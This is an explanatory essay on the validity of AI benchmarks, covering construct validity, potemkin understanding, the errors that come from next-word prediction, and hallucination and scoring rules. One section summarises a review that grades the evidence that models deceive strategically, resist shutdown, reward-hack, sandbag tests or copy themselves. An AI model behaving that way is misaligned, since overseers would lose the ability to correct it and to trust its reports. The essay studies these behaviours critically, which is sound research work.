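Researchers often chose questions for convenience. About 12% of the papers relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and another 27% did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that people can work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Other benchmarks measure an extra skill by accident. About a fifth require answers in a structured format, and a model that gets the answer right but the format wrong can lose the mark.

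The review covers only academic benchmarks published up to 2024, so it is not evidence about the private tests that AI companies run. It also records whether a paper offered evidence of validity, not how good that evidence was.

### Two accounts of what makes a test valid

Suppose a team wants to show that its benchmark measures reasoning. The evidence it needs depends on what makes a measurement of a construct valid, and psychologists disagree about that.

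Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of lawful relations between constructs and observable things. A test of the construct is valid if its scores behave as the network predicts. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) applies this idea to reasoning in language models, starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used map of human mental abilities. In the paper's example, reasoning includes continuing sequences and solving syllogisms. It should correlate with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and be independent of emotional intelligence.

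The researchers would then build a benchmark for each narrow task and check that it agrees with independently built benchmarks for the same task. Each model's reasoning score would be a weighted average of its task scores. Finally, they would test across many models whether the reasoning scores correlate with working memory and not with emotional intelligence. If the pattern holds, the benchmark measures reasoning as that network defines it.

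If the pattern fails, the researchers face Duhem's problem again, because the tests could be poor or the human theory could be a bad fit for language models. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. In such cases he would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is immature. He would keep the human theory as a starting point, since people who hear that a model "reasons" will assume it has the abilities that go with reasoning in a person.

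The psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues rejected the network account in 2004. In their view, a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause the differences in scores. They wrote that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". This objection is stronger for language models, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Scores on a reasoning test and a memory test could therefore rise together even if neither test measured what its name suggests. Freiesleben replies that real causes would leave correlations behind, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition. That is true, but model size alone can satisfy this condition, so meeting it does little to support a benchmark. Predictions that two abilities will *not* correlate are more demanding, because larger models tend to score higher on both.

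The case of Clever Hans makes the causal account attractive. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell's write-up of a lecture at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, describes how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him. Hans failed whenever he could not see the questioner's face or the questioner did not know the answer. He had learned to stop tapping when he saw the questioner's expression change slightly, so arithmetic had not caused his correct answers.

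The causal account is hard to apply to language models because nobody knows what "reasoning" would be inside one. Researchers who study models' internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as addition or recalling facts about Paris, but Freiesleben finds the evidence for broad abilities fragmentary. So on a strict reading of Borsboom, no benchmark could validly measure reasoning in a model. Freiesleben thinks this is too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" help people predict what models will do.

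Testers can adopt part of the causal account without accepting all of it. Pfungst removed a suspected cause and saw the score fall, without ever finding out how a horse's brain represents a human face. Testers can also remove a suspected cause when they test a model, for instance by changing the surface details of a problem while keeping its structure. This can rule out a rival explanation, but it can't prove that what remains should be called reasoning.

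### Validity from patterns of scores

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, tries to put numbers on convergent and discriminant validity. The basic tool is the latent factor model, which psychologists use to infer a few underlying abilities from many test scores:

$$x = Lf + e.$$

Here $x$ is the list of one model's scores, $f$ is a shorter list of its abilities, and $e$ is error specific to each test. Each entry in the table $L$ is a loading, the strength of the link between one test and one ability. Two tests meant to measure the same ability should both have high loadings on it, and a test of something else should have a lower one.

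Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles ranging from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between two subtasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he adjusted for the number of parameters (weights) in each model. Using an ordinary factor model, he found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the subtasks shared. Because this factor also tracked model size, Kearns argues that it was largely a stand-in for size. An earlier study had found a similar factor and called it "artificial general ability".

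His alternative makes each ability depend partly on size,

$$f = w \log n + \varepsilon,$$

where $n$ is the number of parameters, $w$ gives the effect of size on each ability, and $\varepsilon$ is what size leaves unexplained. It also replaces the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, since scores on multiple-choice questions start at the level of guessing and cannot exceed 100%. This version found three main abilities, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns links the third to problems that need several steps of reasoning and keeping track of changes.

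His results suggest that the S-shaped curve removed the dominant factor, though he credits the explicit treatment of size. A version with the curve and no size term found nearly the same three abilities, at 41%, 37% and 14%, and the three abilities in his preferred version still correlate with size.

Kearns then tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a held-out subtask. Their average error was 1.16, against 1.47 for a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. The sample may also contain less information than its size suggests. The earlier study had cut a similar collection from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates, while Kearns dropped only models with incomplete results.

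The method is still useful as a check. A team that reports a correlation between its new reasoning benchmark and an old one should also report how much of it remains after adjusting for model size. But the method only finds groups of scores that move together, and a person has to decide what to call each group. Kearns accepts that his data can't show that any ability causes the scores.

### Exams made for people

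Many benchmarks reuse exams that work for people, such as medical licensing tests. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a good exam for people can be a bad test of models.

1. A concept, such as the haiku, has one correct interpretation, $f^*$, which sorts every relevant text into valid and invalid uses.
2. People misunderstand concepts in few and predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.
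3. A small set of questions $S$, called a keystone set, can therefore be enough to test a person. Any human interpretation that agrees with $f^*$ on every question in $S$ is $f^*$ itself.
4. Good exams for people consist of questions like these.
5. A model might interpret a concept in a way that no person would. It could then agree with $f^*$ on all of $S$ and differ from it elsewhere.

So a model's success on such an exam shows that it understands the concept only if we can rule out these non-human misinterpretations. Mancoridis and colleagues call passing the exam without understanding the concept "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

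"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that exams for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. Its formal result is weaker, establishing that such exams are valid *if* the possible misunderstandings are the same. An exam would also work if models had strange misunderstandings that its questions happened to catch. Whether a particular exam works for models therefore has to be tested.

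The main experiment covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to use the concept. The models failed about 40% of the time at producing an example, and about as often at editing one. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

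The reported failure rate for classifying examples is 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. The models misclassified about 27% of the examples.

One objection is that a correct definition is poor evidence of understanding even in people, since students often recite definitions they can't apply. To check this, Mancoridis and colleagues also required models to classify several examples correctly to pass. The models that passed did only modestly better on further examples. Another objection is that the tasks might be too hard for people as well. The reply to this is weaker, because it only gives examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Giving the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly would answer the objection more directly.

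The researchers also tried two measures in which models grade their own work. In the first, a model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later judged which it was. In the second, it wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting failure rate a lower bound, reasoning that a model that wrongly rejects its own correct answer must also misunderstand the concept. This assumes that every grading error is a misunderstanding, but some may be slips.

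The two measures also identify different models as the worst. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest rates of inconsistency on the first measure, at 0.64 and 0.61, but were among the best three of nine models on the second. OpenAI's o3-mini had almost no inconsistency on the first (0.03) but a high failure rate on the second (0.66). If both are meant to measure a poor grasp of concepts, they lack convergent validity.

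Mitchell's group also found evidence that models can reach right answers without using the intended rule. They gave three AI models and a group of people puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The models received the grids as numbers, and everyone also had to state the rule. According to Mitchell, when people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for models. This evidence is indirect, because a model may not have used the rule it stated, but scoring only the grids would not have revealed the difference.

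All the models in the potemkin experiments are now old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often current models fail. The argument doesn't depend on those rates, because anyone who infers understanding from an exam designed for people still assumes that no model could pass it while misunderstanding the concept.

### Grading the evidence on loss of control

Validity matters most when the claim is about danger. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examine the claim that developers could lose the ability to predict or steer an AI system. They list eight properties that could contribute to this and grade 19 studies that tested for them. Some studies tested several properties, so there are 25 assessments.

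Three of the researchers scored each assessment for construct, content and external validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". They left out criterion validity because there is no accepted standard for properties like deception. A result with any "insufficient" score is "speculative". A result with at least two "reasonable" scores and no "insufficient" is "highly" plausible or implausible, depending on whether it supports or contradicts the hypothesis. The remaining results are "weakly" plausible or implausible. These labels are grades of the evidence, not estimates of probability.

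| Property | Meaning | Assessments for / against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in order to reach a goal | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Planning and acting without supervision | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the reward | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
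| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing an unintended goal that fitted the training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible |

Strategic deception has the broadest support, and that verdict doesn't change even if a stricter grader rescores the studies. But most of the experiments gave the model a goal and strongly encouraged it to pursue that goal. They are better evidence for the claim that models can deceive when a situation pushes them towards it than for the claim that training alone produces deceptive models. The evidence for goal misgeneralisation comes from a single study, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that the behaviour it found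 was goal misgeneralisation.

The verdict on situational awareness is the least stable. A strict grader would make it "highly implausible" and a lenient one "weakly plausible". In the studies in favour, it is hard to tell self-knowledge from memory, since a model may recognise a public benchmark because the questions were in its training data. Only one of the 19 studies earned a "highly" grade, and it counts against situational awareness because models failed a set of tasks designed to test it. The grading rules treat failures and successes alike, even though a failure is weaker evidence than a success when the claim is that models have an ability.

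Two of the verdicts are also in tension. Uuk and colleagues note that some forms of strategic deception, such as deliberately underperforming on a test, require a model to recognise that someone is testing it. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, a network for these properties would link that kind of deception to situational awareness. If the evidence for such deception is moderately good but the evidence points against situational awareness, at least one set of tests may be measuring something else.

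The grades are rough. All three graders gave the same score in 60% of cases, but 79% of their individual scores were "proceed with caution", so they would often have agreed by chance. One standard measure that corrects for chance agreement is only 0.24, and another, designed for lopsided scores, is 0.67. With so many identical scores, the grades also do little to separate strong studies from weak ones.

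The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so its verdict against situational awareness applies to older models. Uuk and colleagues warn that such assessments may always lag behind the newest systems. They found no study with "reasonable" external validity, mostly because the experiments used artificial settings. Better experiments could fix some of this, but a fully realistic test of whether a model can copy itself to outside computers and survive there might let it do so. Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never get strong external validity for the most dangerous properties, so a regulator who insists on it before acting could wait indefinitely.

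## What a training objective does and does not predict

When test scores leave open what a model is doing, it is tempting to look at how its developers made it. People who say that a language model "only predicts the next word" usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Developers trained the model to predict the next word.
2. A system has only the abilities that its training objective names.
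3. So the model can only predict words.

The first premise covers only pre-training, and developers later reward current models for solving mathematics problems, among other things. Anyone who accepts the second premise would therefore have to accept that these models can solve mathematics problems, which the argument was not meant to establish.

The second premise is false, because an objective can reward abilities that aren't specified in it. Suppose a training text contains "351 times 373 is 130923". A model could memorise that product, but there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and most of these multiplications seldom appear in writing. A model that can multiply will predict such texts better than one that can't. Next-word prediction therefore rewards multiplication, though training won't necessarily produce that ability. Similarly, natural selection favours genes that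 leave more copies of themselves, and it has produced humans, who can do algebra.

The conclusion is also less informative than it sounds. Any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities,

$$p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1}),$$

so "predicts the next word" describes the form of the output and leaves open what goes into each prediction. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that human speakers produce one word at a time too.

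### Six slogans

"Just autocomplete" is one of six slogans that Lin (2026) criticizes in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Lin thinks each slogan is partly true but goes wrong by blurring a distinction, and for each offers a question to restore it.

| Slogan | Grain of truth | What it blurs | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Just autocomplete" | Pre-training teaches models to predict the next token. | The training objective and the finished system | How does behaviour change when the model has tools or acts in a loop? |
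| "The average of the internet" | Models learn which continuations are likely. | Everything a model could write and the samples people see | What happens under other prompts and sampling settings? |
| "It just memorises" | Models sometimes reproduce training text word for word. | Information in the weights, in the prompt and in outside storage | Is this output really a copy, or nearly one? |
| "It remembers everything about me", or "nothing" | The weights stay fixed during use, but products may store chats. | The same three places | Where does this product keep information, and how does it reuse it? |
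| "Fine-tuning is a removable safety filter" | Some products do have removable filters. | Changes to the weights and filters around the model | What changes with and without fine-tuning if the filters stay the same? |
| "It thinks like a person", or "understands nothing" | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind. | Competence and agency | Which tasks can it do reliably, and what agency is the speaker assuming? |

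Lin responds to the claim that language models are "just autocomplete" by arguing that a next-word predictor can control a larger system. Software around the model treats some of the predicted text as commands, runs them, and puts the results into the next prompt. In Lin's main example, GeneGPT, researchers connected the language model Codex to public genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin concludes that anyone describing what a model can do should state the tools, the surrounding software and the sampling settings.

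This is good advice about products, but a defender of the slogan could reply that the databases supplied the answers and the model still only predicted text. Lin's question is about the whole system, so it doesn't test that claim about the model. A better test would be to ask the model alone to multiply numbers whose product is unlikely to be in its training text.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished base model, changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so no untouched next-word predictor remains beneath the later training.

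### Predicting where errors fall

There is better support for the weaker claim that a training objective helps predict which tasks a model will do poorly on. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea from biology. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds and retrieve them months later, do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which depend less on buried food. Knowing what problem shaped an animal helps researchers decide what to test. For language models, that problem was mostly predicting the next word of internet text ("autoregression").

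Their predictions have the form "X is harder than Y", never "the model can't do X". This makes them easier to test, because the tester only has to use the same prompt for X and Y, not find the best possible one.

One prediction concerns tasks with a single correct answer, such as decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. By Bayes' rule,

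$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output}).$$

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate sentence fits the coded message. The second, the prior, measures how common the sentence is in ordinary text. Only one sentence fits the code exactly, so a perfect decoder would give every other sentence a likelihood of zero, and the prior would make no difference. A trained model's estimates are imperfect, so several candidates have a nonzero likelihood, and the prior can then determine which one scores highest.

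Suppose a model gives the right sentence nine times the likelihood of a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 20 times as common in ordinary text, multiplying likelihood by frequency favors the wrong sentence by 20 to 9. If the right sentence is 20 times as common instead, the same calculation favors it by 180 to 1. So the model should make more mistakes when the correct answer is unlikely text, even though the decoding rule is the same. McCoy and colleagues assume only that the model's training problem has this structure, not that the model carries out this calculation internally.

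The test of this prediction started with 100 likely sentences from a news service. Swapping in odd but grammatical words of the same length produced a less likely set, and shuffling the words within those altered sentences produced a very unlikely set. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the very unlikely ones. Its mistakes could be fluent. When the right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

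Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a letter-counting task on which GPT-4 scored 97% when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

Rare tasks were also harder than common ones of the same complexity. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

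These results are good evidence for the forecast, since a program that simply applied the cipher rule should do no worse on odd sentences. They are weaker evidence that next-word prediction is the cause. As Ku and colleagues describe, people are more likely to call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, and language models have the same bias, yet people didn't acquire it through next-word training. Any reader who uses context to work out an unclear letter will favour familiar sentences, however that reader learned to do so.

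### What training on reasoning changed

OpenAI's o1 let McCoy's group examine a different objective. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps before answering. If objectives shape errors, o1 should do better on tasks like these. It should also still be somewhat sensitive to probability, because it probably had a great deal of next-word training first.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1-preview, an early version of o1, decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. This 45-point gap is wider than GPT-4's 38, though GPT-4 scored so low that it had less room to fall. o1-preview also tended to write more hidden working, measured in thinking tokens, when the correct answer was unlikely.

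Task rarity had a weaker effect. On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks. But many of its scores were close to 100%, which could have hidden a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", the model sorted the list more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. Other differences appeared in token counts rather than accuracy. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens on the second letters.

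o1-preview dates from 2024, so we can't tell from its scores how large the effect is in today's leading models. Those models may decode short ciphers almost perfectly. If so, testers would need token counts or harder messages to detect any remaining effect.

More recent evidence comes from small models. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tried to measure a model's prior directly. On a logarithmic scale, Bayes' rule turns multiplication into addition, so they wrote a model's observed preference among answers as

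$$y = u + \delta + \eta,$$

where $u$ is the built-in preference, $\delta$ is the evidence in the prompt and $\eta$ is noise. They then gave versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 random strings of letters and asked which shift, from 0 to 25, had produced each one. A random string favours no answer, so $\delta$ is zero and any consistent preference must come from $u$.

All three models that Cheng and colleagues tested had clearly uneven preferences, and each model's pattern was different. This supports the idea that a prior can influence a model's answers even on a task where it is irrelevant. However, these are preferences among shifts, while McCoy's result is about likely and unlikely sentences. A model that wrote "3" more often than "17" in answer to any question would also produce an uneven pattern. Cheng and colleagues didn't connect the preferences to errors on real messages.

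### Why models state falsehoods

Similar reasoning offers an explanation for hallucination, the tendency of language models to confidently state plausible falsehoods. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that pre-training would produce some hallucinations even if every sentence in the training text were true.

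Their proof connects writing true statements to the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training distribution, and half are plausible errors, drawn at random. Any language model can take this test if we count it as answering "valid" whenever it gives a text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Then

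$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is how often the model generates an error, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often it gets an "is it valid?" item wrong, and $|V|$ is the number of valid texts. $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the difference between the share of real texts above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

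The proof treats wrongly accepted errors and wrongly rejected valid texts separately. If the model accepts an error as valid, that error appears as a test item with probability $1/(2|E|)$, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as high. If the model rejects some valid texts, a share of real text lies below the threshold, and in a calibrated model about the same share of its output does too. There are only $|V|$ valid texts, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so little of that output can be valid and the rest must be errors.

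The pre-training objective tends to make $\delta$ small, because if $\delta$ were large, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would reduce its prediction error. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated and predicts text very poorly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can decline to answer.

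Like McCoy's argument, the theorem predicts where errors fall. Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. In an idealised setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen.

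The exact bound is looser because it subtracts several terms, the largest of which is usually $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. With a million examples, that term is about 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed rate falls from 20% to about 8%. With 100 million, the term is only 1.5 points.

The once-only rule predicts few errors about country capitals, which appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. It also predicts few errors in book and article references, since most publications appear in several places, such as databases and authors' web pages, yet made-up references have been a notorious problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a catalogue. This may be true, but it is a second explanation and needs its own test.

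The theorem in a 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues also weakens the slogan about next-word prediction. They note that their analysis covers any model fitted to the distribution of text, whether or not it works one word at a time.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Later training removes many of these errors but not all. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining errors on the way people score models. On most tests a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a guess can only help. They checked ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, and found that only one gives any credit for admitting uncertainty.

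A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model whose answer has probability $c$ of being right can expect

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $c$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0$ there is no penalty and guessing always pays. With $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer costs 3 points (the preprint misprints this as 2). A model that is 60% sure would expect $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ and should decline, while one that is 80% sure would expect 0.2 and should answer.

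Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, and they tested the idea on four leading models from late 2025. The models answered 4,326 short factual questions, first normally and then with a check in which each model answered twice, compared its answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed.

| Model | Usual accuracy, without / with check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without / with check |
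|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers for every model, but a developer would have rejected it every time based on accuracy alone and adopted it every time once the penalty was included. The penalty itself accounts for most of this reversal, since the check also helped all four models when the researchers applied the penalty without telling them. Telling the models about the penalty did improve their scores without the check, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by declining every question.

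The experiment shows how a scoring rule could lead developers to reject a useful fix. It doesn't show that such rules caused the models to guess, because nobody trained a model under a different rule. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the earlier version of the work "entirely theoretical". Kalai and colleagues also concede that tests without a stated penalty are more realistic, since users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

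### Errors about things the model knows

The birthday argument concerns facts that a model hasn't properly learned. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested how often models go wrong on facts they have learned. They wrote 2,925 questions, each describing a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to choose between the two names. It also answered a separate question about each candidate, to test whether it knew the relevant facts.

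The researchers tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, without web access. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In 36% to 80% of the errors, the model had answered both factual questions correctly, and in at most 5.5% it had got both wrong. When the prompt included the two scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors.

The 80% figure is for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which knew both facts for nearly 98% of the questions, so most of its errors were bound to be on those questions. Error rates give a more balanced picture. GPT-5.2 at high effort chose the wrong scientist 6% of the time when it knew both facts and 37% of the time when it didn't. Missing knowledge therefore made errors much more likely, but it can't explain all of them.

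Hu and colleagues think that a frequent association sometimes overrides the detail that should decide the answer. In their example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be there. This resembles McCoy's account, in which models produce common text instead of the correct answer.

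However, the simplest version of the idea failed. If models just favoured famous names, they should make more errors when the wrong scientist is the more famous of the two, but all eight configurations made fewer. Hu and colleagues suggest that the associations are more specific, such as between a person and a prize, but they couldn't measure how often these appear in the companies' training data and say they haven't identified the cause. They also built the questions to be tempting and didn't test whether models would decline to answer, so their results don't test the argument about scoring.

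### Showing that an objective caused a behaviour

All of these studies tested finished models. GPT-4 and o1 had different training objectives, but they may also have differed in size, data and much else that OpenAI has not published. As with the coding assistant that asks before risky steps, researchers can show what causes a behaviour only by comparing two versions that differ only in the suspected cause, which here is the objective.

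In a preprint, Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pre-trained model was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. The later version was less well calibrated. Both versions share the same pre-training, so something in the later training caused the difference. But that training introduced new data as well as a new objective, and the charts can't separate their effects.

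The other comparison, which follows Lin's question about fine-tuning and filters, uses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that refuses many political questions or gives the government's position. Its weights are public, so independent groups could train it further on factual, uncensored answers and run it without the filters in the company's app. The new versions refused less and kept their reasoning ability. This shows that some of the censorship was in the weights. It doesn't show which stage of the original training put it there, because new training can suppress a behavior regardless of where it came from.

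A cleaner test of the scoring argument would train two copies of one base model on the same questions for the same time. One copy would earn 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, while the other would also lose 3 for a wrong answer. Both would then face new questions under identical instructions that mention no penalty. If Kalai and colleagues are right, the second copy should decline to answer more often when it is unsure. If the two copies guessed equally often over several training runs, that would count against the argument.

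Testing the argument about pre-training requires a different comparison, between a model trained to predict a collection of texts in the normal direction and one trained to predict the same texts backwards, from the last word to the first. The second model would never predict a next word, but it would still fit the distribution of the texts. The theorem implies that both models should invent birthdays. If only the first did, the slogan's focus on next-word prediction would be justified.

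Suppose the copy that lost points for wrong answers does decline more often. It may have learned to decline whenever it is unsure, or only when a question resembles those it lost points on in training. Both rules would earn the same reward during training, so telling them apart requires testing what the model learned as well as what it was trained on.

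## How to test what a model has learned

A high training score can be consistent with several explanations of what a model has learned. For instance, a model that lost points for wrong answers may decline questions whenever it is unsure, or only when they resemble the ones it lost points on. To tell these explanations apart, testers need new questions for which the explanations predict different behavior, such as hard questions about a subject that never came up in training.

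If the "unsure" account implies that the model will decline 80% of these questions and the "resemblance" account implies 10%, each question the model declines favours the "unsure" account by a factor of eight (0.8/0.1), and each one it answers favours the "resemblance" account by a factor of 4.5 (0.9/0.2). On questions from the training set, both accounts imply the same behaviour, so the factor is 1 and no number of these questions would distinguish the accounts.

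Knowing the training objective helps predict where a model will make errors, but it can't replace tests like this one. Researchers have used new cases to test two much broader claims: that a model which predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws, and that a model is pursuing a goal its developers never intended.

### From orbits to forces

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted orbits very well but didn't explain them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the two masses and weakens with the square of the distance between them, $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$. Someone who has mastered either theory can predict where Mars will be next month, but only Newton's theory gives the force on Mars, so asking for that force reveals which theory they are using.

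In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this difference to test a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and wrote each system as a sequence of 1,000 positions. They then trained the transformer, which had 109 million weights, to predict the next position in a sequence. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

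If the model has learned Newton's laws, it should need only a few examples to learn any quantity that follows from them. Vafa and colleagues therefore examine its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern a learner tends to settle on when many fit the data. Every learner has one, because a few examples always fit infinitely many patterns. Their *inductive bias probe* has four steps.

1. Choose a world model to test for. It consists of a rule $\phi$ that assigns a state $\phi(x)$ to every input $x$.
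2. Invent a dataset $D$ in which the output depends only on the state, for instance by giving each state a random label of 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on a small sample of $D$, and record its predictions $\hat{m}_D(x)$ for other inputs.
4. Repeat this with many invented datasets, starting from the same trained model each time, and compare the predictions.

A walker on a line with five positions makes a simple example. The walker starts at position 1, and the inputs are lists of moves. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they belong to the same state. A model that has learned where the walker is should give both lists the same label, whatever that label happens to be. The first measure, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is how often this happens:

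$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat{m}_D(X_i) = \hat{m}_D(X_j)\} \mid \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the two predictions match and 0 when they don't, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs of inputs and over datasets. A model that gave every list the same label would get a perfect R-IB without having learned anything, so the probe also measures the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, which is how often inputs in different states get different predictions:

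$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat{m}_D(X_i) = \hat{m}_D(X_j)\} \mid \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\big].$$

With random labels, two different states share a label half the time, so even a perfect learner would have a raw D-IB of about 0.5. The published scores are rescaled so that 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 means perfect.

On the five-position line, every network's top choice of next move was always legal, but the transformer scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older type of network, did better, with 0.78 and 0.92. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on 20 million games of Othello, a board game whose state is the position of the tiles. The transformer scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. A transformer with no Othello training, fine-tuned on the same small datasets, scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had apparently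 not made the transformer more inclined to sort games by board position.

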